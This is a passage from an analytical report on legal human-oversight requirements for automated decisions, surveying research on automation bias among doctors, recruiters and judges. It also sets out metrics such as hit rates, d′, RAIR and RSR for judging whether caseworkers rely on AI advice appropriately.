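### Two hundred recommendations a day

The table compares the tests on five points that matter to the person at the desk.

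| | GDPR, with regulators' guidance | United Kingdom (draft guidance) | California | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Competence to assess the output | Training in the system's logic, limitations and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Competence and training |
| Authority | Can depart from the output in practice | Discretion and authority to change the decision | Authority to make or change the decision | Authority to override |
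| Time | No minimum; workload is a factor | No minimum; review must come before the decision takes effect | No minimum | Enough staff, but no minimum per case |
| Actual review | All relevant data | Relevant data, for every decision | The output and other relevant information | A human decides on suspensions and terminations |
| Protection of the reviewer | None specified | None specified | None specified | Against dismissal and other adverse treatment |

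Suppose a caseworker at the housing office approves 200 recommendations a day to grant or refuse assistance. If she works seven and a half hours without breaks, she has two minutes and fifteen seconds for each. She would finish only 22 if she spent twenty minutes on each file. If 8% of the system's recommendations are wrong, about 16 of the 200 are wrong.

She may well satisfy the requirements on knowledge and authority, because the office has trained her and she can change any recommendation without asking a manager. No law in the table sets a minimum time, so her pace alone does not determine whether a human made the decision. Two minutes may be enough for a single applicant whose payslips match the tax record, but it is not enough for the warehouse worker's file.

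The office's difficulty is with actual review. If the caseworker reads 22 files properly and clicks through the other 178, those 178 decisions fail the British test, just as the red applicants' rejections did. Under the GDPR, the office would have to show that she considered the relevant data in each case, and the Amsterdam ruling suggests that a written procedure would not persuade a court. The section "Proof from records, checklists and standards" covers what could. A private landlord in California whose employee worked at this speed would have the same problem in every case where the employee looked only at the score. At that speed, a work platform's reviewer would have hardly any time to find a reason to override an account suspension, although the law would protect her if she did.

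The office could hire more caseworkers or admit that some decisions are automated. If 140 of the 200 recommendations are to approve and 60 to refuse, the system could make the approvals without a caseworker, leaving the caseworker seven and a half minutes for each refusal. Some of the 16 mistakes would then go through as wrongful approvals. A British office could do this if it offered the safeguards, though the tighter conditions would apply to any application that included details of a disability. An office in the EU would normally need a law that authorises automated approvals and protects the applicants.

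## Whether people reject wrong advice in practice

Even a caseworker with twenty minutes for each file may accept a wrong recommendation from an AI system. The laws are based on the assumption that a trained overseer with the right documents and enough authority will usually notice the error. Much of the recent evidence comes from studies of doctors, because medical cases often have a known correct answer. In the recent research, people gave up correct answers after receiving wrong advice, but they also ignored good advice, sometimes in the same study.

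### Doctors advised by language models

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system built on a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT), and the sources it cited. They judged whether those sources supported CORA's answer and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 of their mistakes and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

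In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, which is when the power to reject advice matters most. Doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these. When they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, but when they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and some doctors may have judged a source supportive because CORA's answer had already convinced them, so the citations did not necessarily cause the difference. Still, staff might find it harder to overrule a housing system that displayed last year's tax record beside its refusal than one that displayed nothing.

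Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent, and the others scored 84.9 per cent. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the harm done by bad advice. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below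 a baseline without AI.

A person who agrees with a wrong recommendation may have reached the same conclusion without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8 per cent of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8 per cent if not. Most of the matching errors would probably have happened anyway, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance. The assistant raised overall accuracy from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. The study lists the assistant's manufacturer among its affiliations.

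In a trial with real patients in Kenya, under-reliance on AI advice was a larger problem than over-reliance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without GPT-4o. The software checked each record as the officer wrote it and showed a red signal for critical concerns. Family physicians later reviewed 1,000 pieces of red-signal advice. They judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

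The reviewers considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. The officers fully accepted the advice in 195 cases, so at least 521 of the unjustified responses involved ignoring some or all of it. Treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of patients with the software and 2.0 per cent without it, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also found no sign of copying in real consultations. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors. The researchers take this as strong evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content, but it could also mean that they paid the chatbot little attention.

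### Recruiters and lenders

The European Commission's in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, examined whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

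One group of 460 professionals decided alone. Another 474 got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that tendency, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women instead, and also against Italians.

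The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust advice because it comes from a machine, rather than automation bias. That explains why they followed the advice so little, but not why they treated discriminatory and fair advice alike. Money may be part of the reason, since most would have earned more by following either AI. In interviews, 13 participants tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

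An experiment reported in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* found much stronger deference to AI. Participants chose between equally qualified men of different ethnic backgrounds. When the AI was severely biased, they picked the candidates it favoured about 90 per cent of the time. Equal qualifications may explain some of the contrast, because the applications gave participants no reason to disagree with the AI. In the European experiment, applicants also differed in education, income and interview score.

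### Earlier results with radiologists

The Kenyan and Pakistani results have older counterparts in radiology, including the best-known experiment on over-reliance, a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. An error rate of 30 per cent after a perfect start is unlikely in practice, so the study shows how strong the effect can be rather than how often it occurs.

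In another experiment, by contrast, 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays gave an AI's advice too little weight, so it did not improve their performance on average. The AI outperformed 78 per cent of them on a standard measure of accuracy. Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops medical AI at Harvard Medical School, described the experiment in a keynote reported in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*.

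Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, similarly concludes that when an AI system exceeds human expertise, its advice may slightly improve people's decisions, but their involvement tends to make the result less accurate than the system's own. The combination can still be much more accurate than the person alone.

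### Judges who override risk scores

Some American judges have worked with risk scores for years, far longer than the hour or two that an experiment lasts. These scores estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence if released before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the research in *Man and Machine* (2026) and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on decisions, partly because judges often override them. In Virginia, judges used the scores less over time and were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, according to a summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026).

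It is hard to measure whether overrides improve decisions, because when a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns how that person would have behaved. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem using bail cases that were assigned almost at random to judges in a large American city. Lenient judges release defendants like those whom strict judges detain, so their cases help show what the detained defendants would probably have done. The study compares each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, so that a judge does not look less accurate merely for being more lenient than the algorithm.

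On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than if they had overridden at random. These are percentages of judges, so they do not show what share of individual overrides were right.

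The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an override rate would not have revealed how the two groups differed. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

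Judges sometimes followed advice for reasons other than accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases with and without a recommendation and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright argues that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for instance, face less blame if a release made on an algorithm's advice goes wrong.

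Housing caseworkers may do better than these judges because a bail judge has to predict behaviour from weak clues, whereas a caseworker can see from the warehouse worker's dismissal letter that the system used the wrong income. A caseworker who overrides the system for such a reason resembles the best judges, who drew on relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, but one who overrides it because an applicant seems unreliable is more like the other judges.

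### What the tested remedies achieve

**Explanations** are the most common proposal for helping people reject wrong advice, but the results are disappointing. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors. In the European hiring experiment, participants saw a grade for each characteristic, so they could see that the generic AI marked women down, but they still followed it as readily as the fair one.

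**Deciding before seeing the advice** should protect a person's own judgement. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 70 American doctors. Those who first wrote down their own assessment scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI's advice and 82 per cent afterwards. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85 per cent. The difference between 82 and 85 per cent was not statistically significant, but the group that saw the AI first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps. The researchers did not add errors to the advice, so the trial does not show whether deciding first helps people reject bad advice. When doctors answered first, the AI received their answer along with the case, and the transcripts suggest that this influenced its opinion, which was meant to be independent.

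**Prompts to reflect** have some support from an older experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Making people wait for the advice, request it or decide first reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an office might struggle to keep using them.

**Warnings about particular outputs** have recent experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, calculated from the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher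 than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial did not test the two cues separately. The traffic light also depends on other models detecting the error, and they might miss it if they lack the same information as the first model. For example, three models that had not seen the dismissal letter could all give the warehouse worker's refusal a green light.

**General training and warnings about bias** have weaker support. Every doctor in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained people still make these mistakes, but not how much training reduces them. Gaudeul and colleagues warned everyone in the generic AI group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, so they could not measure the warning's effect. People still followed the generic AI no less than the fair one. Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent benefits from both training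 and showing how confident a system is.

A remedy can also make people reject correct advice. In the dermatology experiment, doctors who saw no support for CORA's answer resisted wrong advice well, but adopted correct advice in only 34 per cent of the cases in which they had been wrong. With a supporting source, they did so in 76.9 per cent. If the doctors had treated all of CORA's advice as unsupported, they would have kept about 13 more correct answers and lost about 52 corrections. This estimate assumes that the difference would hold across all cases, which the experiment did not test, but it shows why a remedy's effect should be reported separately for wrong and correct advice. The summary of the traffic-light trial gives only a combined score, which could hide some increase in under-reliance.

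### Awareness without reduction

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that the Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias does not expressly require anyone to reduce it. A provider could treat this as a duty to notify and add a paragraph to the instructions for use. That might achieve little, since even a 20-hour course did not prevent a large drop in scores in the Pakistani trial.

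Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the wording may be cautious because researchers still disagree about what causes automation bias and what helps. But the focus on awareness leaves out useful measures. A lighter workload, for example, may make a caseworker less likely to defer without making her more aware of the tendency, and the housing office controls her workload, not the software company. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers share the duty, and that Article 14's requirement of "effective" oversight calls for measures that make automation bias less likely. That reading gives the article a purpose, though a provider could reply that legislators would have asked for a reduction in bias if they had wanted one.

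They also warn against overcorrection. Because automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, a provider might encourage overseers to reject too much, to the detriment of the deployer and the people affected. The Kenyan results suggest this concern is realistic, since the officers often disregarded sound advice even without such encouragement. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the best approach, but expect little support for requiring this everywhere because of the cost.

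### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, goes further and questions whether laws should rely on overseers at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Sterz and colleagues' summary allows his argument to be set out in four steps:

1. Governments rely on human oversight to protect people from the mistakes of algorithms.
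2. People cannot reliably provide that protection, because they miss errors and also override correct outputs.
3. Training, confidence scores and similar aids do not consistently solve the problem.
4. A rule that requires oversight anyway makes a flawed system look safe, and so helps to legitimise its use.

Green concludes that institutions should have to show that people can oversee a system before they rely on such oversight.

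There is good evidence for the second step, that people cannot do the job reliably. They can sometimes do it, since doctors kept their correct answers in 31 of 48 cases and one judge in ten improved on the algorithm. On the third step, the traffic-light trial is an encouraging exception, but one trial with written cases is not enough to settle the question.

The fourth step is partly a claim about politics, which these experiments do not test, but the law provides some support for it. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the AI Act can exempt a system from the high-risk category if it only supports a completed human assessment and a person properly reviews the result. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and the exemption takes no account of automation bias. The promise of human review then removes the duties meant to make that review effective. HCAMag also cites a survey in which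 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review. Applicants would find this less reassuring if they knew that reviewers in one experiment followed a severely biased AI 90 per cent of the time.

### Designing for fallible overseers

Laux accepts much of the evidence but draws a different conclusion. In an earlier article on "institutionalised distrust", he borrows from democratic theory the idea that officials need checks because they may not be wise or honest. Applied to AI, this would mean expecting overseers to make mistakes and designing institutions to limit the damage. He and Ruschemeier list practical options, such as testing people's susceptibility to bias before appointing them and making teams more diverse. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations monitor overrides and outcomes instead of leaving everything to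 individuals.

The bail study suggests a way to apply this approach. If one judge in ten overrides well, a court could learn from that judge's methods and limit the discretion of those who consistently do worse. In a housing office, experienced caseworkers could review unusual files. The reviewer needs different information from the first caseworker, or a different task such as phoning the applicant, because two caseworkers who both trust last year's income figure will miss the same mistake.

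Green's demand for evidence is compatible with this, but much depends on what happens when the evidence is missing. If the law dropped the oversight duty and let the system continue, the warehouse worker would lose even her small chance that a caseworker reads page four. It makes more sense to make continued use of the system depend on the evidence. An office that cannot show that its caseworkers catch serious errors would have to improve the arrangement, limit the system to tasks that don't depend on caseworkers catching its errors, or stop using it. That would be costly for small offices, and evidence from one office may not apply to another with a heavier workload. "Testing staff with planted errors" covers how an office could obtain such evidence.

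Fink argues that people can give applicants a hearing, which is a reason to keep a person involved even if that does not improve accuracy. Most of these experiments do not count against this argument, because they measured whether people spotted errors, not whether people listened. The argument supports contact with the applicant more than it supports a caseworker who only sees a recommendation on a screen.

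### When the system is usually right

Most of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. Even those older models often did better alone than doctors did with their help. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

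As a system improves, an overseer has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs that she might wrongly overturn. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of errors that she corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she overturns. If all mistakes count equally, her review helps only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, which means *p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

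Suppose a caseworker corrects half of the system's errors and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of its correct recommendations. If the system makes 80 errors in 1,000 files, she corrects 40 and adds about 18, leaving 58. If a better system makes only 10, she corrects 5 and adds about 20, leaving 25. Her review would more than double the number of errors, although she works as well as before. To reduce errors with the better system, she would have to overturn fewer than about 0.5 per cent of its correct recommendations.

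A reviewer who rarely meets an error may also become worse at catching one, though a trial in lung pathology gives some grounds for optimism. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3 per cent), and that only 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting one of its errors. However, pathologists in a trial may be more alert than they would be after a year of routine work, and the figure of 12 does not show how many of the other errors they would have made without the model.

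Rajpurkar proposes that the AI handle the cases in which it is confident and clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. Sterz and colleagues describe a related method in which the system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, limiting people to this set made people and system together more accurate.

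Such arrangements give people fewer chances to overturn correct decisions, but they fit poorly with European law. A housing system that refused applicants without a caseworker would be making automated decisions under the GDPR, and a person who may choose only from the system's options cannot fully override it. The system's confidence is also a poor guide when it lacks a crucial fact. It could be very confident about the warehouse worker's income because last year's records were complete.

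Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If a wrongful refusal leaves someone homeless, while a wrongful approval costs the office money that it can partly recover, correcting five wrongful refusals may be worth several extra wrongful approvals. This is another reason to give caseworkers more time for refusals, starting with files that contain documents the system has not read.

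## Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

In the bail study, the judges who improved on the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who did worse. To judge its caseworkers' overrides, a housing office therefore has to look at which recommendations they reject. For each application, it needs the right answer, the AI's advice and the final decision. For some measures, it also needs to know what the caseworker would have decided alone, because a person who accepts wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it, as often happened in the Spanish consultations.

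Asking staff how much they trust the system is no substitute for measuring how they rely on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and argue that trust ratings do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. A person may trust a system only because it tends to agree with her. Many of the experiments also counted how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but these counts do not distinguish cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

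### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two housing offices each use the same AI system for 1,000 applications, each of which can only be approved or refused. The system is wrong on 100 of the 1,000.

| | Office A | Office B | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 | 7 | 0 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 30 | 63 | 0 |
| Override rate | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 60 | 93 | 100 |
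| Wrong final decisions | 90 | 156 | 100 |

Office A's caseworkers remove a net 10 errors, while Office B's add a net 56. With this system, an override rate of 7 per cent could mean as few as 30 wrong decisions, if every override corrects an error, or as many as 170, if none does.

Checking whether overrides were justified would help, since 40 of Office A's 70 were, compared with only 7 of Office B's. But it would not reveal the 60 errors that Office A accepted. To estimate how many errors its caseworkers accepted, an office has to establish the right answer for a sample of the recommendations they followed.

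### Recognising errors and deciding to intervene

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error by the AI, so rejecting a wrong recommendation is a *hit* and rejecting a right one is a *false alarm*. Office A's caseworkers rejected 40 of 100 wrong recommendations, a hit rate of 40 per cent, and 30 of 900 right ones, a false alarm rate of 3.3 per cent. Office B's rates are both 7 per cent, so its caseworkers did no better than chance at telling wrong recommendations from right ones.

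The theory separates how well people recognise errors from how readily they act. Imagine that each recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion in the caseworker. Wrong recommendations usually arouse more, but some look perfectly normal, and some right ones look odd. In the standard model, suspicion follows one bell curve for right recommendations and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

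d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50 per cent gives 0, and lower rates give negative numbers. For Office A, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(3.3%) is −1.83, so d′ is about 1.58. For Office B, the two z values are equal, so d′ is 0.

A d′ of 1.58 means that if a caseworker in Office A compared a randomly chosen wrong recommendation with a randomly chosen right one, the wrong one would seem more suspicious to her about 87 times in 100. In Office B, the wrong one would seem more suspicious 50 times in 100, which is no better than chance.

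The *threshold* is how suspicious she must be before she intervenes. Researchers often express it as c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], where a positive value means she is reluctant to intervene. Office A's threshold is about 1.04.

A manager who saw that Office A missed 60 errors might tell caseworkers to be more suspicious. Suppose this lowered their threshold without improving their sensitivity, and they caught 70 errors instead of 40. They would also overturn about 131 correct recommendations. With the 30 errors they still missed, the office would make 161 wrong decisions, slightly more than Office B. To catch more errors without this side effect, caseworkers need a better way to recognise them, such as a screen that shows which documents the system has not read.

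The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs. In the notation of *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, V is the value of a correct response and C the cost of a mistake. The standard rule is to intervene when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a right one:

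β = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (V of leaving a right one + C of a false alarm) ÷ (V of a hit + C of a miss)

With 900 right recommendations, 100 wrong ones and equal stakes, β is 9. If Office A's caseworkers used that β and their sensitivity stayed the same, they would catch only about 27 errors and overturn about 13 right recommendations, leaving 86 wrong decisions. By this standard, they currently intervene a little too often.

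Suppose that missing an error does three times as much harm as overturning a right recommendation. β falls to 3, and the caseworkers should catch about 54 errors and overturn about 62 right recommendations. That leaves 108 wrong decisions, more than the AI's 100, but the weighted harm is about 200, compared with 300 if nobody intervened. An office therefore has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is before it can say whether its caseworkers intervene too often.

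Accuracy alone can hide a change in how much evidence people require before they say yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. People who received AI recommendations required less evidence than people without AI, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Knowledge of the task improved people's ability to tell whether the theme was present but had no effect on how much evidence they required. An office should therefore report both misses and false alarms. The experiment tested whether people found themes, not whether they caught AI errors, so it does not show that recommendations make overseers miss more errors.

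Small tests give unstable figures. If a caseworker catches all five errors in a test, her hit rate is 100 per cent and z becomes infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, which gives 5.5 ÷ 6, or 92 per cent. Even with this correction, catching three of the five errors instead of two raises d′ by about 0.4. An office therefore needs much more data to rank individual caseworkers fairly than to judge them as a group.

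### Whether the AI changed the decision

The hit rate does not show why Office A accepted 60 wrong recommendations. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by having people decide, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. It counts only cases where the advice differs from the person's first decision and the final decision matches one of them.

Suppose Office A had recorded first decisions, and caseworkers disagreed with the AI in 180 of the 1,000 files. These are the possible results:

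| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Result | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | 90 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 20 |

*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of useful advice that people adopt, and *relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of right answers that they keep when the AI contradicts them:

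RAIR = correct reliance on the AI ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right = 90 ÷ 120 = 75%

RSR = correct self-reliance ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong = 40 ÷ 60 = 67%

Office A's RSR is much higher than its hit rate of 40 per cent because the AI misled caseworkers in only 20 of the 60 files. In the other 40, they had made the same mistake before they saw the advice. The office might reduce the 20 by making it easier to disagree with the AI, but to reduce the 40 it would have to improve how caseworkers read files.

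Researchers disagree about whether those 40 count as over-reliance. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used what they call the traditional view, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, take a view closer to that of Schemmer and colleagues. They call a person over-reliant only when she follows advice on a problem that she would solve better alone.

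Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases of agreement because nobody can tell whether a person who already agreed with the AI was relying on it or on her own judgment. Leaving them out makes sense for studying the AI's influence but is less useful to a regulator. If the caseworker and the system both overlook the dismissal letter, the warehouse worker loses her housing assistance and the file does not affect either rate. An office could have an excellent RSR even if its caseworkers tended to miss most of the same things as the system.

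A deployer also needs a standard for judging the two rates. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person with AI performs better than either the person or the AI alone. Office A meets this standard because its caseworkers would have made 160 errors alone and the AI would have made 100, but together they make 90.

In their own experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, using a selection on which the AI was right only half the time. People who saw the AI's advice with highlighted words scored 56.3 per cent, up from 53.9 per cent before they saw it. On these averages they met the standard, although their RAIR was only 39 per cent. People who saw the advice without highlighting did slightly worse than they had alone, so they did not meet it.

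The standard can also be too strict. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if an AI makes rare, random errors that nobody could detect, a less accurate person should always follow it. But she would then only match the AI's performance, and so would fail their test, which requires her to exceed it.

Averages can hide a dangerous pattern here too. In the dermatology experiment, Chanda and colleagues calculated a RAIR of 64.3 per cent and an RSR of 64.6 per cent, which look balanced. But doctors rarely resisted wrong advice when a source seemed to support it, and the overall RSR did not show this. A housing office could check for a similar pattern by calculating the rates separately for applicants who had recently lost a job.

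### Separating too much trust from misplaced trust

Office A's caseworkers follow the AI in 110 of the 180 files where they first disagree with it. They might do better by following it more often, or by following it just as often but in different files. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two problems by comparing people with an imaginary decision-maker who uses the available information as well as possible.

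Their *reliance level* is the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from her first answer. For Office A this is 110 ÷ 180, or 61 per cent. The appropriate level is the one the imaginary decision-maker would have. If the files always contained enough information to show whether the person or the AI was right, she would follow the AI in the 120 files where it was right, a level of 67 per cent. By this definition, Office A under-relies on the AI.

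Guo and colleagues then calculate how much each problem costs. They can use any payoff, such as money or avoided harm. With one point for each correct decision, Office A's results are:

| Quantity | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, R₀ | Always following the better of the two, here the AI | 900 |
| Actual performance, B | What the caseworkers achieve with the AI | 910 |
| Best at the same reliance level, Rᵐ | Following the AI 110 times, but in the best 110 files | 950 |
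| Benchmark, R | Choosing correctly between caseworker and AI every time | 960 |

The benchmark is 960 rather than 1,000 because the caseworker and the AI are both wrong in 40 files, and the framework only allows a choice between their two answers. The largest possible gain from combining them is R − R₀, or 60 correct decisions. The losses are shares of that gain:

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀) = 10 ÷ 60 = 17%

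Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀) = 40 ÷ 60 = 67%

"Discrimination" here means telling good advice from bad, not unequal treatment. Office A achieves the remaining 17 per cent of the possible gain. Its caseworkers would improve only a little by following the AI more often, and much more by choosing better when to follow it. A general message to trust the system more, or less, would therefore be the wrong remedy.

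Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they re-analysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this hurt their performance very little compared with following it on the wrong questions.

In another re-analysed experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants at spotting fake reviews that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers. If the same were true in a housing office, caseworkers could not improve much on the system, however carefully they chose between its answers and their own.

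This framework fits the idea of appropriate reliance better than counting right and wrong acceptances, because it can account for what a person could have known. For example, a dismissal letter that never reached the office would lower the benchmark, which would reduce the caseworkers' discrimination loss.

But the benchmark is hard to estimate. Almost every file is unique, so few identical cases exist to show how often the AI is right. The benchmark will be too high if it assumes that the ideal decision-maker could have predicted the known results, so Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases. The framework doesn't work well when people can choose an answer between their own and the AI's, as when setting an amount of benefit. It also doesn't distinguish a caseworker who misjudges the AI from one who misjudges her own ability.

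### When the measurements themselves are doubtful

All these calculations require a right answer, and sometimes there isn't one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker want overseers to detect unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, so someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. If the system refuses 30 per cent of applicants with disabilities and 20 per cent of others, whether that is an error depends on whether fairness means equal refusal rates or equal accuracy for both groups. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that a system cannot satisfy all definitions of fairness at once.

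An office could have two experienced reviewers decide a sample of files independently and treat their agreed decisions as right. It should report how often they disagreed, because leaving out disputed files would make the work look easier than it is. Successful appeals are a weaker source of right answers, since many people with good cases never appeal. The office also knows the right answer when it plants an error itself, but planted errors raise other problems (see "Testing staff with planted errors").

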